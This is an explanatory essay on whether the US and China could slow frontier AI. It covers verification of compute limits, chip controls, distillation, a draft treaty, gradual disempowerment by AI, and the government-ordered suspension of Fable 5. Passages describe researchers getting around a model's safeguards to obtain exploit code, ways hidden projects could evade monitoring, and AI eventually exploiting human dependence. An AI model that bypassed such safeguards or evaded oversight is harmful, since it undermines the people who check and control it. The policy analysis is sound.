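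Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, objects to making a speed limit the subject of the talks. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who has worked on international rules against money laundering, agrees that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. Because the two governments do not trust each other, Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which work would slow or stop when those signs appeared. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim would be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying was the better choice.

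Governments may find it easier to agree to brake if a warning sign appears than to halt immediately, because no government has to give up anything on the day it signs. But they would later have to agree on whether a warning sign had appeared. Lifland expects bitter disputes over this even within one country, because nobody can measure the risks well. He prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could check without first settling how dangerous a model is.

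It is also unclear how China would interpret an American pause. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts saw Amodei's call for pacing and Washington's refusal of a moratorium as two ways of containing China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

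These suspicions are a reason to doubt the plan, but the plan also tries to address them. A proposal to slow down while restricting China's chips is easy to dismiss as a way of staying ahead. A halt to American research that China could observe would be harder to dismiss, because the Americans would be giving up some of their lead. But the plan's last step is for the United States to try to slow China down if the talks fail, and that could still make the opening pause look like a threat.

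If China kept working at full speed during an American pause, the American lead would shrink every month, so the United States might have only about six months to find out whether China was willing to stop too.

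## Whether the ability to build AI can be contained

The six-month estimate assumes that China can keep getting the ideas, models and chips it needs. Without some of them, it would catch up more slowly, and an American pause could last longer. If all of them spread freely, even a joint American and Chinese pause might only let someone else take the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* guesses that, without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years.

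### What spreads easily

Diffusion is the spread of the knowledge, models and hardware that people need to build or run advanced AI. Knowledge and models spread easily. An engineer can describe a training method in a short paper or take it to a new job, and a finished model is a set of files that anyone who obtains them can copy. Hardware spreads less easily because a frontier data center needs many thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of power, which can't be copied like files.

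Skilled people fall somewhere in between. The treaty proposal estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A government could keep track of those few hundred, but it would have much more trouble tracking the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, many of whom could do a lot with published methods if they had enough chips.

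### The chip supply chain

Nvidia designs most AI chips but relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors and probably produces most AI chips in only two or three plants. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines TSMC needs to print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and two or three companies dominate that market. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites these figures.

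A refusal at any of these stages holds up everything after it. If ASML stopped selling its machines, TSMC could not expand its most advanced production, and if TSMC stopped making AI chips, Nvidia would have little to sell. A few governments could therefore limit the supply of new chips by regulating a few firms. The firms are unlikely to restrict supply on their own, because they would lose enormous sales.

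This power has gaps. It affects only new chips, and those already in data centers will keep working for a few years. A developer who can't buy chips may be able to rent them over the internet from a data center in another country. China also has an emerging supply chain, and every restriction gives it another reason to complete it. The proposed treaty would restrict sales of chipmaking machines more tightly than sales of chips, because a country that quit the treaty would have an advantage for a few years if it had bought chips, but could keep making them for much longer if it had built factories.

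### Open models and distillation

The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the frontier, which fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. Many American companies already run them. These models also took surprisingly little compute to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 alarmed American investors, took about 4×10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 5×10²⁴.

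Followers can also distill models that nobody has released for download by sending them many questions and training on the answers. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that on September 8 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

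People disagree about how much distillation has helped China catch up with the United States in AI. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official as saying that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. All of these sources were anonymous, and both sides had something to gain from their version, so the reports do not settle much. If the American official is right, the United States could lengthen its lead by policing who uses its models, but if distillation is a minor factor, a crackdown would annoy customers and delay China only a little.

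Distillation is also unlikely to take a developer past the model it is copying, and companies can choose not to release their best models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A competitor could learn from that model's answers only by stealing it or getting inside access.

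### How quickly training gets cheaper

Those charts appear in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan also disclosed there that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates had usually been too high. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls this very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute, because building something dangerous may take much less compute than the treaties' designers assumed.

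Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more. Nesov guesses that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3×10²⁶ operations, and that techniques developed since then would cut this to about 10²⁶. If so, the outlook is less bad for treaties meant to stop the strongest models. But if the second guess is right, the computation needed to build the same model fell by about two-thirds within a year.

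*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. It then uses three families of Llama models, each built with the same methods at several sizes, to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. It attributes the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms.

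At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a sixth as many next year and a sixth of that the year after. The table also shows how long the training would take on two sets of H100 chips, if they ran at half their top speed with low-precision arithmetic and had no other technical problems.

| Years from now | Operations needed | On 1,000 chips | On 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
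| 0 | 10²⁶ | 3.2 years | 200 years |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁵ | 6.4 months | 33 years |
| 2 | 2.8×10²⁴ | 1 month | 5.6 years |
| 4 | 7.7×10²² | 22 hours | 8 weeks |

A fixed legal threshold therefore covers less every year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In about 15 months, a developer could match the capability of today's 10²⁶ models while staying below that threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so most of the Claude models in Kaplan's disclosure would already fall below it. Lawmakers can lower a threshold, but each reduction brings in more universities and small companies whose work is harmless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that better chips increase computing per dollar about 1.3-fold a year, on top of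 any gain from algorithms.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year, and an earlier estimate by some of the same researchers was threefold. Nobody knows whether the rate is the same for small and large training runs. The rate also counts only the final run, not the failed experiments before it, so someone who had to rediscover the methods rather than read about them would need far more compute than the table shows.

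### Why followers do not catch up automatically

The leading companies can use the same improvements and have far more chips to use them on, so in four years the frontier will have moved past today's. The improvements therefore don't mean that everybody will soon have frontier AI.

Ho and colleagues model a system's capability as k × ln(F) + b, where F is the compute used in training, b is the quality of the algorithms and k is how much additional compute helps. They estimate k is about 0.168 and b rises by about 0.3 a year. A developer who adopted every new method but never added compute would therefore gain about 0.3 points a year. The frontier has gained about 0.55 a year, so this developer's models would keep improving but fall further behind.

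Suppose the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, but the leader always trains with ten times as much. With the same algorithms, the leader's score is higher by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39. The frontier takes roughly eight months to gain that much, so the follower stays about eight months behind indefinitely. This is close to the seven-month gap that Epoch AI measured between China and the United States. The agreement may be luck, since the values of k from the separate Llama families give anything from six to ten months. But it suggests that a large advantage in chips could preserve a lead even if every algorithm leaked.

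Progress at the frontier has also sped up. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error OpenAI's models make in predicting text after the first stage of training had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured this on its own code, so the acceleration may be smaller on other text. Even so, a follower now has to improve faster than before to keep the gap from widening.

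This is somewhat reassuring for a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but it is little help to anyone who fears a particular capability, such as designing a dangerous virus. Followers would get that capability some months after the leaders, and people with a few chips would get it some years later, even if the frontier had moved far ahead by then.

### How governments could check a limit

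Countries will hold back on AI only if they expect their rivals to, so a limit on AI needs some way to catch cheating. Each of the main methods misses some kinds of cheating.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips, from the factory to the data center | Smuggled chips, and older ones whose owners hide them |
| Satellite images and power use | Large sites | Small sites, and what the chips at a known site are doing |
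| Inspectors and sensors on site | Forbidden training at declared sites | Undeclared sites |
| Company logs of computing work | How much compute goes to research | False or misleading entries |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret projects with many people and chips | A few researchers with ordinary hardware |
| Whistleblowers | Cheating that employees know about | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

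The methods work best together and on large projects. According to the treaty proposal, governments would probably find a data center with 100,000 H100s easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily. It is uncertain whether they would find one with 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. This is reassuring for now, because a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years to carry out 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms improve sixfold by next year, the same site could then reach the same capability in about six months.

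Inspectors at a known site still have to distinguish training from serving customers, which most proposals would allow. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than serving did, so inspectors could allow only slow connections between chips. Engineers could also build chips that report or limit their own use. The treaty proposal cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to make such chips secure enough to use in countries that might try to cheat.

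AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who could question staff, check records and examine hardware would make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. The comparison is fair only for computing sites that the inspectors know about. Larsen and Dean, who want companies to log all their computing work, concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. That might be tolerable for a rule meant to slow research, but 6 percent of a very large company's compute is still a lot to lose track of if the rule is meant to stop research altogether.

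Another approach is to limit a model's performance instead of the compute used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the same measure of prediction error that Cotra and colleagues studied. A company would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, because it would apply no matter how little compute a model needed to reach a given loss. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Outsiders would also need access to the model itself to measure its loss, which they cannot do by satellite. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development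 inside frontier labs*, the company plans to give several outside evaluators that kind of access, but this would not give them a right to inspect every company's models.

Research on how the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could check each other's AI development is at an early stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) groups the options into those that rely on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and describes some as much more mature than others.

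### A treaty that limits research as well as chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed attempt to put these methods together. Four MIRI researchers drafted it as a full treaty, with articles and commentary. It sorts new training runs by size:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
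- Smaller runs need no permission.

Members would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They can carry out 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so groups too small to require inspection would also be too slow for forbidden training.

With sixfold gains, however, those 16 chips could reach the capability of a present-day 10²⁴ run in about four months next year, and in three weeks the year after. This is why the treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Developers could still work on medical tools, self-driving cars and other specific applications.

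The drafters say they are not excited about restricting research, but they give two reasons for it besides the steady gains. First, progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would at the threefold rate. Second, researchers might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs few chips, and then monitoring data centers would achieve very little.

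To enforce these rules, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organizations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The draft cites precedents for much of this. A 1946 American law made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and after the Cold War an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. The draft also cites American export controls on encryption, but those failed.

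The treaty's ban on research seems to be the hardest part to enforce. A project with thousands of chips leaves a trail of purchases and electricity bills, but three people with a new idea may not. The drafters acknowledge this, but argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban would slow progress a great deal even if some people broke it. That is plausible, since today's pace depends on thousands of people publishing, hiring and testing ideas on expensive machines. But a ban would also give governments authority over what scientists may study and publish, which would alarm many of the people who fear AI.

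The inspection rules have a different weakness, which is that either the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own sites. The council governing the treaty would begin with only those two countries, and both would have to agree to any surprise inspection. Neither would be likely to join without that veto, and using it would itself raise suspicion. Each would also keep watching the other with its own spies and satellites. If a country built forbidden AI anyway, the draft allows members to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, to disrupt the project. It describes this as self-defense, even against countries that never signed, so enforcing the treaty could start a war.

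One of its assumptions is also out of date. The drafters wrote in 2025 that running existing models did not seem to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that this would change if AI could do a large part of the research. AI systems now do a growing share of it at the leading companies. Inspectors would therefore also have to monitor what existing models were being used for, which the drafters expected to be much harder.

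### Which control can last

Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, and the treaty does not try to. It would cap further training of older models at 10²³ operations, which would prevent large improvements but not small changes, such as removing safeguards. Its limit on chips would not keep people from running such models either, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Running millions of copies would still require a large data center, so governments could limit how widely people used a released model even though they could not remove it.

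Governments could control the frontier for longer, because building the most capable models still requires a great many advanced chips. If the United States, China and the countries that host the main chip firms agreed, then for several years they could probably prevent anyone else from advancing the frontier.

How many years containment could last depends mostly on research. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year while governments limited only chips, then after four years 16 H100s could match a present-day 10²⁶ run in about eight weeks of training. Reaching that point would take about six and a half years at the older threefold rate, and about two at 50-fold, the top of the range that Ho and colleagues found. A LessWrong user replying to backslashN likewise concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed, so a pause cannot last as long.

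These dates are for capabilities that already exist. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, but it may be far more than today's models use, which would give governments longer. Limits on chips alone might well provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work, but they would not provide the decades that MIRI's researchers think may be necessary. For that, governments would also have to slow the research, which would be the hardest part for them to detect.

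## Whether dependence on AI makes withdrawal impossible

A government that could find every AI chip might still not dare to switch them off, because too many people relied on them. Samuel Butler, an English writer who lived in New Zealand for four years, described a similar trap. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, he got hold of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. In June 1863 he applied Darwin's theory to machinery in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, signed "Cellarius".

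In *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler argued that people breed machines by keeping the useful ones, much as nature selects animals, and that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and thought they would live fairly comfortably. He then recommended destroying every machine immediately. If readers replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that would prove "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

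Butler may not have meant it. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Darwin, he explained that the chapter on machines in his later novel *Erewhon* was only meant to show how someone can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion.

The weak step in the 1863 letter is the move from "we cannot destroy them" to "we serve them". Victorians could not have given up machinery without great hardship, but a steam engine had no aims and could not exploit their dependence. A city likewise depends on its water pipes without being governed by them. Dependence becomes subjection when somebody can exploit it, for instance by demanding something in return for continued supply. With AI, the exploiter could be the company running a model, the government with power over that company, or eventually the AI itself.

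Butler also saw that machines needed people to build, feed and repair them, and he expected machines to treat people kindly for that reason. The comfortable future he predicted therefore depends on machines continuing to need people.

### How people could keep authority but lose influence

Jan Kulveit, who objected to the Mechanize founders' pessimism about coordination, and his colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) that if institutions no longer needed people, people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. In their view, institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because institutions have never been able to run without them.

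For over a century, about 60 percent of American economic output has paid for labor, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies make what ordinary people want because those people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people wanted.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gave even harsh rulers a reason to educate their subjects and to avoid provoking them too far, since soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines might need its citizens even less.

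Culture has had a similar safeguard: ideas could spread only through people, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas to one another would weaken that safeguard. Even in a milder outcome, human culture might flourish but lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but which remain marginal within modern states.

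Dependence on AI could make withdrawal impossible even if citizens still voted and politicians still signed laws. The politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them, and what existing law meant. People could end up in a position like that of a conquered people even though nobody had conquered them.

Competition pushes firms to depend on AI, because a firm that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers also face taxes and rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. And once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop learning to do it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. This seems likely to do the most to make withdrawal difficult. If employers stop training junior accountants now, a firm that wants to stop using AI in ten years will find few experienced accountants to hire.

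Some remedies could make withdrawal harder. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government while it no longer depended on their work or taxes, so they could not threaten it with a strike. People might then find AI too hard to give up and also lose the leverage to make anyone withdraw it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that the drift could begin while people still have their jobs. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than work people do alone. If those teams were also more efficient, competition would still make them more common.

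### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. In these scenarios people only look on, although workers have often organized against new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI. AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the loom-breakers were.

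Jedlička also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to change its development. If many people believed a forecast of disempowerment, their reactions could then prevent the disempowerment.

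American voters have given him some evidence. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, cites a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count in which voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. These voters did act, but many of them were worried about electricity and water, and a company that loses a vote in one county can often build in another.

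Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and governments to use AI to predict and prevent unrest. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, because people can resist effectively while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička's example of the loom-breakers is awkward for his argument because the looms stayed, and he concedes that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. He also allows that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. His critique gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but much less reason to expect that people will prevent it.

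Jedlička's paper also helps explain why withdrawal could get harder. Early choices can lock a society in, because later investments build on them. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists": AI companies, their employees and suppliers, and everyone else whose living depends on AI's growth. Hawaii's sugar planters became such a bloc within about a decade of the treaty that enriched them.

### How much people rely on AI now

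AI use is widespread but mostly light. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs tracker based on the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports results from Gallup's survey of workers, and *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) covers a separate study that Gallup helped run. The most detailed evidence on what firms do with AI comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026.

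| Measure, United States | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| Computing and publishing firms that use AI | Over 60% | Lichtenberg |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Kemp |
| Employees who use it at least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |
| Employees who use it daily | 16% | Kemp |
| AI-using firms that use it in three or fewer business functions | 57% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
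| AI-using firms that use it only to help with tasks | 66% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms with job cuts linked to AI | 2% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |

Business use of AI has grown quickly, though by less than a direct comparison of survey figures suggests. At the start of 2025, only about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

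None of these figures measures dependence directly. A hospital might use AI for a single task and be unable to manage without it, while an office worker might use it every day for emails that were easy enough to write before. To measure dependence, researchers would need to know how quickly people could go back to their old methods and what they would lose by doing so. The best indirect evidence comes from the working paper, which found that the most common uses of generative AI were writing, analyzing documents and searching for information. People did all of these without AI a few years ago and mostly still know how. Larger firms are more exposed. The 18 percent of firms that used AI during the survey employed 32 percent of the workers.

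Lichtenberg reports that unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for technology workers as a whole. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that AI is weakening hiring, particularly of younger people. These could be early signs of anticipatory disinvestment, although a weak job market usually hurts young people first anyway.

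The economy may depend more on building AI than on using it. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 percent of the country's output. Companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026. Goldman estimates that construction connected with data centers has 319,000 more jobs than its normal trend, or about one in every 500 American payroll jobs. Contractors in the trades that build data centers were still hiring in November 2026, when total payrolls fell by 6,000.

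Much of this support is temporary. The American Edge Project estimates that the boom will create about 4.7 million construction jobs, which end when the buildings are finished, but only about 697,000 permanent ones (Fortune, 2026). Goldman also thinks the boost to growth from AI investment is close to its peak, so some of it may fade even if nobody slows AI down.

Stopping the extra hardware spending would reduce American output by less than the full 2.1 percent, because many of the chips come from Taiwan. If half the money went on imports, the direct loss would be about 1 percent. That would be a serious shock and might cause a mild recession, but people have lived through worse. AI stocks fell after September's calls for a slowdown, which suggests that falling share prices could add to the damage.

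### How long it takes to remove a model

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), had a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted". The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees warned that removing the models once they were entrenched would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

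The figures of years and billions of dollars come from older technology. In 2012 a congressional committee warned about telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The two committee chairmen fear that AI is following the same pattern, but in their foreword they write only that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

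Replacing a model within months is more plausible for a single company, which can often connect its software to a different model and then test and adjust it. Removing a model from a whole economy could take much longer, because companies adapt models, rename them and build them into products without disclosing where they came from. The chairmen want to restrict Chinese AI, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but their account of the telephone equipment is a fair example of officials recognizing a problem years before they paid to fix it.

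The Chinese developer of an open-weight model can't switch off a copy that Airbnb has already downloaded, but Airbnb still depends on the developer for new versions, which the developer can charge for or refuse to release. The House Homeland Security Committee says some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. By contrast, a developer that runs a model for its customers on its own computers can cut them all off at once.

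### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had to do this in June 2026. On June 9 it released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, and Anthropic described it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

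Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After the American government learned of their report, Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

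Although the directive did not forbid Americans to use the two models, Anthropic disabled both for everyone that same day because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic obeyed the directive but complained, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that if the government treated every narrow bypass this way, all frontier developers would essentially have to stop releasing models.

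Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the suspension ended. The company tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide starting July 1.

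Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the controls lifted, so the government may have had better reasons than the published ones.

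The suspension is strong evidence that a state can withdraw a leading model within hours. The government only had to send a letter to a company that was willing to obey it, without a new law, treaty or international inspectors. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order was more effective than the Pentagon's threats earlier in the year, which did not make Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use. Butler's test was whether people could bring themselves to destroy their machines, and in this small case officials turned one off without hesitation.

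It was an easy case, though. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it. Customers could go back to Anthropic's older models or use a competitor's. The government had no power to recall Kimi K2.7, which could do the same things that had alarmed officials. Development also continued. By early July Anthropic had announced a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, in its *Newsroom*, and it has since released a stronger version of Fable.

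Nobody has tried anything like the more demanding test of withdrawing every frontier model at once, after businesses have relied on them for years and laid off the people who used to do the work.

### Three costs of holding back

People who say that society can no longer do without AI often combine three costs that fall on different people.

Switching off existing models immediately harms the customers who use them. This harm, which Butler wrote about, grows as customers forget older methods and lose the staff who knew them.

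*Forgoing the next model* denies people benefits they don't yet have. These could be very large. A better model might speed up the search for a cure, and patients who die waiting for it suffer a real loss. But hospitals and banks don't yet rely on the next model, so they wouldn't break down without it.

Companies lose value when investors who expected fast growth are disappointed. The loss can begin the day somebody announces a slowdown, even if every customer's service continues unchanged. It also affects builders, chip makers and anyone whose pension fund owns AI stocks.

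| | Switching off existing models | Forgoing the next model | Disappointing investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company delays a model by weeks | No | Briefly | Slightly |
| All frontier companies slow down | No | For months or years | Yes |
| All frontier companies pause | No | Until the pause ends | Severely |
| Governments recall existing models | Yes | Probably | Severely |

A slowdown therefore imposes the second and third costs but hardly any of the first. Customers might even get better service, because companies could shift computing from research to serving them, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration of pacing. One important exception is that a strict pause would have to stop developers from using existing models for AI research. Developers would lose something they already rely on, but pharmacies and airlines would not be affected.

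Investors could also lose less than they fear if all the leading companies slowed down together. Each company could sell its current model for longer before a rival made it obsolete, and could save much of the money it would have spent on a successor. These gains would not offset the losses of Nvidia, the construction firms, or a company that had borrowed heavily on the promise of much better models. A company that slowed down alone would probably also lose customers.

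So dependence is a weak objection to slowing AI down in 2026, though a reasonable one to switching it all off. The objection will get stronger, because each new model people go ahead with will, within a year or two, be one that somebody would have to switch off. A government that thinks it might someday need to withdraw AI could prepare by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to keep staff who can work without it.

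Slowing the development of frontier models would not stop dependence on AI from growing. Three-quarters of American businesses do not use AI yet, and they could adopt existing models during a pause. Kulveit and colleagues think even incremental progress could disempower people, so a pause would give society more time to respond but would not remove the incentives that worry them.

For now, a slowdown would take away little that users already have. Investors, chip makers and the leading companies would lose the most, and they have far more influence over the decision than users do.

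## What the warnings of 2023 to 2026 led to

By autumn 2026, some of the people with the most influence over that decision had publicly asked for slower AI development, including the heads of companies that might lose money from a slowdown. Their next actions, and those of their governments, are the most direct evidence of whether people who see a threat and control its source will act.

Almost anything can count as acting, so it helps to sort the responses:

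- A *statement* puts a view on record and changes nothing else.
- *Monitoring* lets outsiders see more of what developers are doing.
- A *safeguard* changes how a model behaves, how well its developer protects it, or who may use it.
- *Slowing* makes more capable models arrive later than they otherwise would have.

Statements and monitoring can help companies prepare to slow down together, because each company has to know what the others intend and check what they do. But a company can make many statements and do a lot of monitoring without delaying anything.

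### The calls of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

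No frontier company announced a pause. Google revealed in May that it was already training its next model, Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticized the letter and did not present this as a response to it. So for part of those six months OpenAI was doing roughly what the signers wanted, apparently for its own reasons, and outsiders can easily mistake such a gap in a company's schedule for restraint.

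Few of the signers had any say over what the companies did, so the letter is a poor test of whether recognizing the risk leads to action. A better test is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published that May. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, but none of them announced a slowdown.

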